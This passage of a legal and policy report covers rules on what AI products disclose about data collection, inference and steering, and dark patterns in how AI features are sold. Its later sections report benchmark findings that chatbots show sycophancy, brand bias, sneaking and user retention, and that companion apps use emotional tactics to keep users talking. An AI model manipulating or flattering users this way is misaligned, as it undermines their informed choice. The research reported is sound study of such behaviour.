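The AI Act has no general safe harbour for outside testers. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which helps employees and contractors but not a student with a test account. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise of safe harbour, and the promise does not bind the makers of other components in the product. A researcher who takes apart the filter app might therefore have the provider's permission and still receive legal threats from the company that supplied the face model.

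## What must a provider tell people about what its AI collects and infers?

The law rarely requires providers to tell people everything their products collect and infer, which leaves outsiders with more to search for. The main US federal rule for most consumer apps is a general ban on deception, which prohibits omissions only when they are misleading. European law requires notice even if nobody has been misled. Some US states have stricter rules for faces, voices and recorded conversations.

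### The FTC's deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement that it still applies. A practice is deceptive if:

1. a company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead people;
2. it would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

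The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled, or that the company meant to mislead them. A provider therefore can't avoid liability by explaining that a programmer added the capability by mistake.

An undisclosed inference is usually an omission. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, an omission is misleading if people needed the missing information to avoid a false belief they could reasonably hold. It is not deceptive merely because the information would have been useful. If the invented filter app's store page claims the app uses the camera only to place filters, the age estimate makes that claim false. Without such a claim, the FTC would have to argue that users reasonably assume a filter doesn't estimate their age. The people West and colleagues interviewed assumed something like that.

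The FTC judges the overall impression a product gives, so accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. If a product is aimed at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, a clause thirty paragraphs into a filter app's privacy policy would do little to inform the 13-year-olds the app is popular with.

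Materiality is often the hardest part to establish for an inference. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are omissions that significantly involve health or safety. For other claims and omissions, it may need evidence such as a reliable consumer survey. In the follow-up survey by West and colleagues, some people said they had changed their habits, which is the right kind of evidence, but the survey was far too small to prove a case.

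The filter app's legal position would therefore depend on what it said and what it did with the estimate:

| What the app does | Likely strength of a deception case |
|---|---|
| Estimates age, discards the number at once, and makes no claim about the camera | Weak, because few users would choose differently |
| Keeps the number on the phone after claiming that the camera only places filters | Stronger, because the claim is false and presumably material |
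| Sends the number to an advertising company and mentions this only deep in its privacy policy | Strong, especially if the app is aimed at children |

The test also applies to companies that advertise a capability they don't have. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the FTC's case against a media conglomerate and two smaller firms over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted adverts using conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. The FTC also alleges that they falsely claimed people had agreed to the listening. The proposed orders would require the conglomerate to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each.

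None of this creates a general duty to disclose profiling. A petition has asked the FTC to create one for companies that use AI for commercial profiling and price manipulation. The agency took comments on the petition until 23 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

### Changing the terms afterwards

A provider's own privacy policy may forbid it from training a model on its users' photos. In February 2024 the FTC warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to adopt looser data practices, such as using data for AI training or sharing it with other companies, and tell users only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its privacy policy.

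The warning concerns data that people handed over under the old terms. If the filter app promised in 2024 not to train on photos, it can't cancel that promise in 2026 for the photos it already holds. Users can stop uploading photos, but they can't take back the ones they have already given. The app would run much less risk if it announced the change prominently, applied it to new photos, and asked for consent before using the old ones.

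The 2024 warning was a blog post by FTC staff and created no new rule, but it relied on earlier cases. In 2004 the agency accused Gateway Learning, the company behind the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, of changing its policy to allow data sharing without telling customers or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar accusation against a genetic testing company.

### The proposal on hidden steering

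On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed applying the deception test to AI products' answers. It reasons that AI companies have advertised their systems as trying to give the best answer they can, so customers reasonably expect them to. By that reasoning, a company that secretly trains its system to pursue a different aim would be deceiving its customers. The advertising the FTC cites includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" (PPC Land, 2026).

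Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC does not object to hallucinations (false answers that result from technical limits) unless the company misrepresents how common they are. A company may also pursue aims other than accuracy if it discloses them. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

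President Trump ordered the proposal in December 2025 as part of an effort to limit state AI laws. Its main example is a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC argues that this law could push developers to distort accurate results to avoid liability for discrimination, and that complying with a state law is no defence to deception. No court has yet tested that argument.

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that there is no unaltered model to measure distortion against. A freshly trained language model only continues text. Developers have to make many choices to turn it into something that answers questions, and the three groups argue that the US Constitution protects those choices as speech. They compare the proposal to a federal agency making newspapers carry a disclaimer if the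 agency thinks their ideology affects their reporting.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment. That reply is convincing if a company has made a specific claim and its own documents show that it trained the model to do something else. It is much less convincing for a general promise of accuracy, because the proposal doesn't define the boundary between routine safety training and forbidden steering.

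The proposal is not in force. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish it for comment, and comments closed on 31 July. DiResta still described it as a proposal on 19 August, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law. The law firm BCLP (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

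### Steering and collection compared

An outsider would need different evidence to prove hidden collection, which takes something from users without their knowledge, than to prove hidden steering, which changes what they receive. A proxy can record a photo leaving the phone, and the recording is good evidence whatever the company says. An auditor looking for steering can compare a model's answers with each other or with another model's, but nobody can observe the answer the model would have given without the steering. The best evidence of steering would be the provider's training records or its standing instructions to the model.

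Cases about data collection also raise fewer constitutional problems, because a regulator can decide whether an app sent a photo without judging what the app said. The three groups that oppose the steering proposal accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' data practices, security promises and billing.

A product can hide both an inference about its users and a sponsorship. For example, an AI caption writer might estimate a user's age and mention a sponsor's anti-wrinkle cream in captions for older faces, without disclosing either practice. The FTC could act on the undisclosed inference and the undisclosed sponsorship without deciding what an accurate caption would have been.

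### Notice and purpose under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them at the time who it is, why it wants the data, what legal ground it relies on, who will receive the data and how long the company will keep it. If the data comes from another source, the company generally has a month to tell the person.

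The company must also collect data for specific purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original one, the context, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Even if the new use is compatible, the company must tell people about it before it starts. GM's change from helping drivers in an emergency to selling their location data would be difficult to defend under these rules.

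The GDPR covers "any information relating to" a person who can be identified. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data, even though they were opinions. By the same reasoning, an age estimate stored with a user's account is personal data even if it is wrong. The court had taken a narrower view in 2014, when it held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, although the facts in the file were.

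The law gives some inferences stronger protection. In 2022 the court ruled that information counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it, in a case where publishing the name of an official's partner could have revealed the official's sexual orientation. A company that infers a user's health or sexual orientation therefore normally needs explicit consent or another narrow justification. Age and sex don't have this extra protection, so the filter app would need only an ordinary legal ground.

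The notice rules refer to data collected from a person or obtained elsewhere. They do not expressly mention facts a company infers, though regulators expect companies, in their guidance, to explain profiling. People can request a copy of what a company has inferred about them, but their right to transfer data to another provider covers only data they supplied. The law is also less clear about an estimate that a phone makes and discards within milliseconds without linking it to an account.

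California has a similar rule. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that when consumers ask what a company holds about them, the company's answer must include the inferences it has drawn.

### Notices under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them, clearly and no later than their first exposure. The maximum fines for breaking this rule are the same as those for providers of general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's high-risk duties, which also cover many of these systems, but not this requirement.

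Two bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Organisations may not infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. They also may not use biometric data to infer certain sensitive traits, including race, religion and sexual orientation. This second ban does not cover age or sex.

The definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a chatbot that judges a user's mood from typed messages does not need to give this notice. Detecting a smile does not count either, unless the system uses the smile to infer an emotion, as an app does when it records smiles as a measure of mood.

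The duty falls on whoever uses the system in a professional capacity. A shopping mall that estimated its visitors' ages from their faces would have to tell them. The duty is less clear for the filter app, because the person using it at home is exempt and the provider could claim that it only supplied the software. That claim would be weak if the provider collected the estimates for its own purposes.

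### Faceprints in Illinois and beyond

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company, before it collects a person's faceprint or voiceprint, to state in writing why and for how long it is collecting it, and to get the person's permission in a written release (*Google BIPA Complaint*, 2026, a suit over voiceprints). The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue over a violation without proving any further harm.

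The law has already affected where companies offer some products. Amazon's Ring doorbells have a feature called Familiar Faces that recognises visitors. According to the law firm Hagens Berman, Amazon does not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of strict local laws. Google says the similar feature on its Nest cameras is not available in Illinois, according to Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026). The 2026 lawsuits over both products therefore come from people elsewhere, who have to rely on other laws.

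In *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com Inc*, Charles Sigwalt of Virginia alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature has scanned the faces of guests and passers-by since December 2025. He says that the feature captured his face when he visited friends and family, and that Ring stores face data for up to six months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sued Over Ring Security Camera Facial Recognition Feature* (2026). Amazon declined to comment on the suit, but it had already answered some questions from Senator Edward Markey. In a February letter, Markey (2026) reported that owners choose whether to turn the feature on, but that Amazon gives people in front of the camera no way to consent.

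The plaintiffs also argue that leaving out the places with strict laws shows that Amazon knew about the privacy problem. The omission does show that Amazon had considered those laws, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing in Virginia, because a company may reasonably sell a product where it is legal and withhold it where it is not.

The proposed class actions over Nest allege that Google stores faceprints of people who walk past its cameras, without their consent. Virginia residents filed one of them, and the Daily Journal's *Class action claims Google Nest cameras collect facial data without consent* describes alleged violations of California and Virginia privacy laws. The Nest and Ring suits don't need to prove that face recognition exists, because both companies advertise it. The capability is hidden only from visitors, who may not notice the camera.

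The suit over Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, does rely on the Illinois law. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that Cesar Padilla, an Illinois user, uploaded selfies and asked for images such as a professional headshot. He alleges that Grok took and kept faceprints without his written consent. A suit against Google makes a similar claim about photos people uploaded to Gemini for editing, according to the radio station Cities 92.9.

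Unlike the doorbell cases, both suits raise the technical question of whether the numbers an image model must compute to redraw a face can also be used to recognise the person in another photo. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law did not cover Facebook's "face signatures" of non-users because they could not identify anyone. If other courts agree, the plaintiffs will need evidence of what the models compute, and the filter app's age estimate would probably fall outside the law. The suit over NameTag is stronger on this point because NameTag's purpose was to recognise people.

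### When the ability to listen is enough

California's 1967 wiretap law forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation. A company that takes part in a conversation is not eavesdropping on it, but the law is harder to apply when the company brings in an AI vendor to transcribe or analyse the conversation.

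In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's software secretly transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it was just a tool for those companies, like a tape recorder, and that its terms barred it from training models on the calls without the companies' permission. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She held that it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did.

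There is a good textual argument for this "capability test". A separate clause of the law already punishes using information from an intercepted call, so requiring actual use under the clause on reading would make one of the two clauses redundant. The test also means callers don't have to prove actual use, which they can't see. In Google's case, the companies could have let it train on the calls without asking the callers.

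The argument against the test is that nearly every cloud service can technically read what it processes. If that ability were enough for liability, a vendor that only transcribed calls for a client could owe $5,000 for each call, even if it kept every promise in its contract. Some judges had earlier treated such vendors as extensions of their clients. The law is also a criminal statute, and courts normally resolve serious doubts about such statutes in the defendant's favour.

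Later rulings have not settled the matter:

- In August 2025 another federal judge applied the capability test and let a case proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes phone orders for restaurants. The plaintiff also alleged that ConverseNow used the calls to improve its own products, so her case depended less on the test.
- In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the defendant in a case about Meta's tracking code on an eating-disorder clinic's website. He found no evidence that Meta had read the data while they were in transit, and urged California's legislature to rewrite the law.

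The test concerns a vendor that already has someone's words and could reuse them, so it is a poor fit for a model's latent capabilities, such as being able to guess a person's age if asked. A company can avoid the dispute by telling callers at the start that an outside vendor's AI will process the call and getting their consent.

### Deleting the model

When a company builds a model from data it should not have had, it keeps most of the benefit even if it deletes the data. The FTC has therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the model too.

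The best-known example is Everalbum, whose photo storage app, Ever, had a feature that grouped photos by the people in them. According to the FTC, Everalbum said it would not use face recognition unless users turned it on. From May 2018 it gave that choice to users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU, but for everyone else the feature was on and could not be turned off until April 2019. The company also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete faceprints made without consent, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos and videos.

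The FTC used the remedy again in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its stores. In 2024 it ordered the antivirus company Avast to delete browsing data and the products and algorithms derived from it. In January 2025 it finalized an order against the location-data company Gravy Analytics that also covered products made from the data.

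The 2026 OkCupid case did not include this remedy, although Clarifai says it has deleted the models it trained on the dating site's photos. The FTC may also become more reluctant to order deletion because of the federal government's AI Action Plan, which tells the agency to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation" and to revise old orders that do so. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, partly because of the plan. But that order concerned what customers might do with the tool, not how Rytr had obtained its data, so setting it aside does not undermine the reasoning in the Everalbum case.

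European regulators have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, said in December 2024 that an authority could order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model if lesser measures would not be enough.

Deletion works best for a small model trained for one purpose, like Everalbum's. For a general-purpose model, the improper data may be a tiny fraction of the total, and retraining could cost many millions of dollars. Regulators may prefer to make the company leave the data out when it trains its next version. The company may also have used the model to train other models, or installed copies on customers' phones. An outsider can check whether a new version of an app still contains the model, but would need the company's records to find out whether it had kept a copy on its own servers.

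## When is the way an AI feature is offered a dark pattern?

A provider can tell users about an AI feature and still offer it in a way that leads them to accept something they would have refused. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term in 2010 for tricks he had seen on websites. AI companies have strong reasons to use dark patterns because they want training data and subscription revenue to cover computing costs.

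### Four common types

A hidden option is an available choice that the interface leaves out or buries. Cookie banners are the classic case. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found in a small experiment that moving the "reject" button off a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on a later page. The best-documented AI example is the cheaper plan without AI that Microsoft allegedly concealed from its Australian subscribers.

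With preselected consent, the provider turns the option on by default, and users who don't want it must notice it and turn it off. In August 2025 Anthropic asked existing users of its chatbot Claude to accept new terms in a pop-up with a large "Accept" button. Below it was a smaller switch, already on, that allowed the company to train models on their chats. Anthropic disclosed the change, but users who clicked "Accept" and left the switch on agreed to the training without making a separate choice. In a 2019 case about cookies, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

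An obstructed exit makes leaving or refusing harder than joining. In 2024 Meta told European users that it would train AI on their public posts. According to complaints by the privacy group noyb, users would be included unless they found a form and gave personal reasons for objecting. Meta postponed the plan and went ahead in 2025 with a simpler form.

Nagging means repeating a request until the user gives in. Suppose the invented photo-filter app makes its dormant function for grouping photos by person available, and asks users to enable it every time they open the app. The only options are "Yes" and "Maybe later". Each request is harmless on its own, but if a user chooses "Maybe later" 30 times and then "Yes" once, the function stays on permanently.

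### Persuasion, pressure and deception

The filter app could promote its photo grouping honestly by saying, "Find every picture of your daughter. We will make a faceprint of everyone in your photos." If the yes and no buttons are equally clear, this is persuasion, because it gives users a true reason to agree and leaves them able to refuse.

If the app claimed that users had to enable grouping to keep their photos, it would be deceiving them. The FTC's deception test, described in the previous section, was written for false beliefs like this one. But if the app told the truth and put the "no" button three screens away, nobody would believe anything false, though some people would give up before reaching the button. Laws against misleading conduct are harder to apply to this kind of pressure.

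Australia has passed a law partly to close this gap. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, describes a ban on conduct that manipulates consumers, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which they decide, if it causes or is likely to cause them detriment. Manipulation need not involve dishonesty, and detriment can include wasted time. The government's explanatory notes exclude "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted" sales practices. Parliament passed the bill on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the lawyers Lane, Rajagopalan and Lee (2026). That is too late for the case against Microsoft, which relies on older rules about misleading customers.

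### Microsoft 365 and the missing third option

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced that subscribers would pay more from their next renewal. It also had a "Classic" version of each plan, without Copilot, at the old price:

| Plan | Old price, and Classic price | Price with Copilot | Extra cost over a year |
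|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, paid yearly | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 |
| Personal, paid monthly | A$11 | A$16 | A$60 |
| Family, paid yearly | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 |
| Family, paid monthly | A$14 | A$18 | A$48 |

Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court in October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically. A blog post and two emails told them about the new price and how to cancel, but did not mention Classic. To learn that it existed, a subscriber had to open the account page, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

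The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the filing that opened the case, alleges that Microsoft made three false claims: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that their only choices were to do both or to cancel. It argues that the emails implied these claims by leaving Classic out, since readers would expect a message about their options to list them all. It also alleges that Microsoft hid Classic on purpose, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of Copilot.

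The ACCC credits the discovery of the hidden plan to reports from consumers, particularly those who had started to cancel and seen the offer, and to discussions on forums such as Reddit. Only existing subscribers who were prepared to cancel could find the plan, so the techniques for finding hidden capabilities would have been little help. No unusual data was leaving anyone's computer, and a new account would not have received the emails or the offer.

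The ACCC's case would be much weaker if few people had wanted Classic. If a quarter of the 2.7 million would have chosen it, they overpaid by A$40 to A$60 each, or roughly A$27 million to A$40 million a year in total. The true share is unknown, and the court's estimate of it matters to both sides because the ACCC is seeking compensation for customers as well as penalties. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if the court can't determine the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

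### Microsoft's apology and its defence

On 6 November 2025, ten days after the filing, Microsoft (2025) apologised. It acknowledged that it could have communicated more clearly about the plan without AI to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel". It emailed them an offer to refund the difference in price since their first renewal after 30 November 2024 if they switched to Classic by 31 December. A subscriber who had paid the higher monthly price for Personal 12 times would receive A$60.

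The offer gave subscribers the information that the earlier emails had left out. But it still favoured the more expensive plan, because anyone who ignored the offer stayed on that plan and got no refund.

Microsoft is nevertheless fighting the case. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an Australian law firm's account of the defence, reports that Microsoft accepts that the blog post and emails did not mention Classic. Its main arguments are that:

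- people who subscribe to software expect it to change, so adding Copilot was an ordinary update;
- Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary and inferior product for people about to leave, and companies don't normally advertise such offers to everyone;
- the emails told subscribers how to manage their subscriptions, and a blog post and support article in January 2025 described the switch to Classic.

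The second argument, that Classic was just a retention offer, is the most interesting, because few people would call a phone company deceptive for offering a discount to a customer who rings to cancel. Classic was inferior in one respect, since Microsoft warned that it might not get new features. But unlike a discount, which gives a departing customer a new price, Classic let people keep what they already had at the price they already paid. Microsoft also listed Classic in its apology among "the full range of Microsoft 365 subscription options", which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

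The January articles are a weaker answer. Microsoft sent the first email between 31 October 2024 and 31 January 2025, so many subscribers received it before the articles existed, and an email about a price rise gives readers no reason to search for a support article. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with its main arguments, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader. The firm considers Classic's temporary nature more relevant to the remedy than to whether Microsoft broke the law.

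No judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026. The undisputed facts are that Microsoft offered a cheaper plan and left it out of its messages about the price rise. The court still has to decide whether the omission was misleading. The ACCC's claim about motive is still an allegation, and the best evidence for or against it would be internal records of why Microsoft placed the offer where it did.

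Other regulators have reacted differently to the same change:

- Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in June 2026. It is concerned that Microsoft did not make clear that it had added AI to the subscription, and that it moved customers to a dearer plan by default. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) says this may also count as an "aggressive" practice, meaning one that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice.
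- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened one on 27 July. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), its page on the case, promises an update by the end of 2026 and stresses that it has made no finding. In the UK an annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, reports.
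- New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint from the consumer group Consumer NZ.

### Amazon Prime

The leading American case concerns Amazon's Prime shopping subscription, but the same law applies to AI subscriptions. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had signed up millions of people to Prime without their informed consent and then made it hard to cancel. For some shoppers, for example, the button to complete a purchase did not clearly say that it would also enrol them in Prime.

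Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages with a total of 15 options. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC also had internal documents in which employees discussed the unwanted sign-ups. One employee called the pursuit of subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". The FTC alleged that executives slowed or rejected clearer designs because these would have reduced the number of subscribers.

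The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. For subscriptions that renew automatically, the Act requires sellers to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms.

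Amazon settled for $2.5 billion on 25 September 2025, days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel, and pay for an independent supervisor.

The documents gave the FTC evidence of intent that an outsider would struggle to get, but anyone with a Prime account could have counted the clicks. An AI company would have the same difficulty explaining why its assistant takes one tap to add and six to remove.

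### The EU's rule on interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: making one choice more prominent, asking again after the user has chosen, and making it harder to end a service than to start it.

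The Commission applied the rule in December 2025, when it fined the social network X. X had once given blue checkmarks to accounts whose owners it had verified, but later sold them to any subscriber without meaningfully checking who they were. The Commission concluded that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic. The fine also covered X's obstruction of researchers and failings in its public archive of adverts.

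A Dutch case involved something closer to an AI feature. Facebook and Instagram use algorithms to choose posts based on a profile of each user, and must also offer a feed without profiling. The campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep users on the feed they chose, and treated the switching back as a prohibited dark pattern. Meta said it would appeal.

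Article 25 has two large gaps. It covers only online platforms, which broadly means services that publish content from their users, so it does not obviously cover an office program or a chatbot. It also does not apply to practices covered by the EU's consumer or data protection laws. The Italian authority is therefore using consumer rules against Microsoft, and a pre-ticked box consenting to AI training is mainly a matter for privacy regulators.

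The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of the remaining gaps in consumer law. In a 2024 review, the Commission estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It consulted the public on the act between July and October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act will not affect any of the current cases.

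### Finding dark patterns at scale

Regulators look for dark patterns through sweeps, in which staff use many products in the same week. In early 2024 consumer authorities from 26 countries checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. They found at least one possible dark pattern on 76% of them and more than one on 67%. They did not assess whether the designs were illegal, and they did not choose the websites and apps at random, so the figures can't be applied to the whole internet.

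A sweep takes many people, and researchers have tried to replace them with software. Mathur and colleagues built the first large crawler for this purpose in 2019. It worked in three steps:

1. The program visited about 11,000 shopping websites, opened 53,000 product pages, put items in the basket and went on towards checkout, as a customer would.
2. It cut the pages into blocks of text and grouped similar ones, so that thousands of messages such as "only 2 left" ended up together.
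3. The researchers read the groups and decided which were dark patterns.

They found 1,818 examples on about 11% of the websites. Of these websites, 183 used deceptive messages, such as countdown timers that had no effect when they ran out. The program compared only text, so it missed tricks that depend on colour, size or position, and the true share was probably higher.

Newer systems detect dark patterns from screenshots. UIGuard (2023) used image recognition and written rules to find them in phone apps. It found 77% of the examples in its test, and 82% of the designs it flagged were dark patterns. AutoBot (2025) divides a screenshot of a website into buttons, boxes and text, then uses a language model to judge each in context. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of dark patterns found with the share of flags that are correct.

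Such scores can make a system look more dependable than it would be in a real search, where dark patterns may be rarer than in the test. Suppose a detector finds 90% of dark patterns and wrongly flags 5% of innocent screens:

| 10,000 screens, of which | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| half have a dark pattern | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| one in ten has a dark pattern | 900 | 450 | 67% |
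| one in a hundred has a dark pattern | 90 | 495 | 15% |

In the last case, a regulator would spend most of its time on false alarms, so a detector is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving a breach.

A detector that judges one screen at a time also can't recognise a pattern that spans several screens or days. On any one screen, nagging looks like a polite request. The Microsoft emails looked like an ordinary price notice, and only a comparison with the cancellation page revealed the omission. An AI agent that can use a browser could make this comparison by signing up, waiting for the emails, trying to cancel and recording every offer, but it would need paid accounts and months to do it.

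### Manipulative replies from chatbots

A chatbot can steer its user through what it writes, without any button or box. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad test for this. It has 660 prompts in six categories:

- Brand bias: favouring the products of the company that made the model.
- User retention: encouraging the user to treat the chatbot as a friend.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with the user's beliefs, even when they are wrong or harmful.
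- Anthropomorphism: presenting itself as having human feelings or experiences.
- Harmful generation: producing dangerous or misleading material.
- Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while supposedly only rewording it.

The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies and had three language models judge the replies, after comparing the judges with human reviewers on a sample. On average, 48% of the replies contained the behaviour the prompt tested for. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. Anthropic's Claude 3 models had the lowest averages.

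The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often chatbots manipulate people. Some categories are also broader than the usual meaning of a dark pattern. A model that distorts a sentence while summarising it may be bad at summarising, which harms the user without benefiting the company. Brand bias and user retention fit the term better, because the company gains from both.

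*DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a later benchmark of 401 examples labelled by experts, tests whether models can recognise manipulative text. Models scored between 65% and 90%, and had particular trouble with replies that undermine a person's ability to decide for themselves. Tests that use language models as judges, as *DarkBench* does, may therefore misjudge some replies.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 replies that six popular AI companion apps gave to users who said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the person talking, such as expressing hurt or hinting at something the user would miss. These tactics are the conversational version of an obstructed exit. One of the six apps used none of them, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

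The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective one led people to write up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as they did when the chatbot let them go. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did, which is good evidence that the replies did not simply make the chats more pleasant. The study does not establish whether the companies wrote these replies into the apps' instructions or the models picked them up in training.

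The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping someone in a chat for five more minutes probably wouldn't meet that standard, but doing so to a lonely teenager every night for a year might.

### Is the term too vague to enforce?

Businesses made this objection to the Australian bill. According to the Parliamentary Library, the Australian Industry Group, an employers' group, argued that companies can't tell what counts as manipulation, and that courts might later condemn common practices such as messages urging customers to hurry. A committee of the country's main lawyers' body doubted that existing law had a gap. Consumer groups instead complained that the draft contained no plain ban on unfair practices.

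Experiments answer part of the objection, because they measure how much a design changes what people do. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered about 2,000 Americans a paid service to protect them from identity theft, which the participants believed was real. Each person saw one of three designs:

| Design | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral, with a plain choice to accept or decline | 11.3% |
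| Mild, with "accept" preselected and a less direct way to decline | 25.8% |
| Aggressive, with several more screens to get through before declining | 41.9% |

If the neutral design shows what people wanted, more than half of those who accepted under the mild design would have declined under the neutral one. The aggressive design made people noticeably angrier, but the mild one did not. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect subtler designs, which may be the most profitable for a company that wants to keep its reputation.

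A large effect in these experiments doesn't by itself make a design wrong, since an honest advert also raises sales. A better test would also ask people afterwards what they had agreed to, and whether they still wanted it once someone explained the alternative. In the Microsoft case, researchers could send one group of subscribers the original email and another group the same email with a sentence about Classic added. If far more people in the second group chose Classic, the omission affected people's choices.

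Courts may not easily accept such evidence. In *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), an Australian submission to the OECD, the ACCC acknowledges that its evidence of harm from manipulative design differs from what courts have traditionally been asked to accept. Another limitation is that volunteers in experiments make their choices in a few minutes, on a design that only resembles the real one.

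The objection is weakest against narrow rules. The FTC won $2.5 billion from Amazon without having to define a dark pattern, because the 2010 law requires companies to disclose their terms, get consent and make cancelling simple. Britain is adopting similar rules for subscriptions, due in spring 2027, according to the law firm TLT. Such rules can cover hidden options, pre-ticked boxes and obstructed exits fairly precisely, and a limit on how often an app may repeat a request would deal with much of the nagging.

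The vagueness is a problem for designs that no such rule describes. An assistant that is on by default, with an easy-to-find off switch, annoys some users and pleases others. A chatbot's warm goodbye may be kind, a way to keep someone online, or both. Companies cannot be sure whether a general ban on manipulation covers such designs until courts have decided some cases. Regulators would do better to begin with designs that a company's own tests showed users did not want.

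## When is bundling an AI feature unlawful tying?

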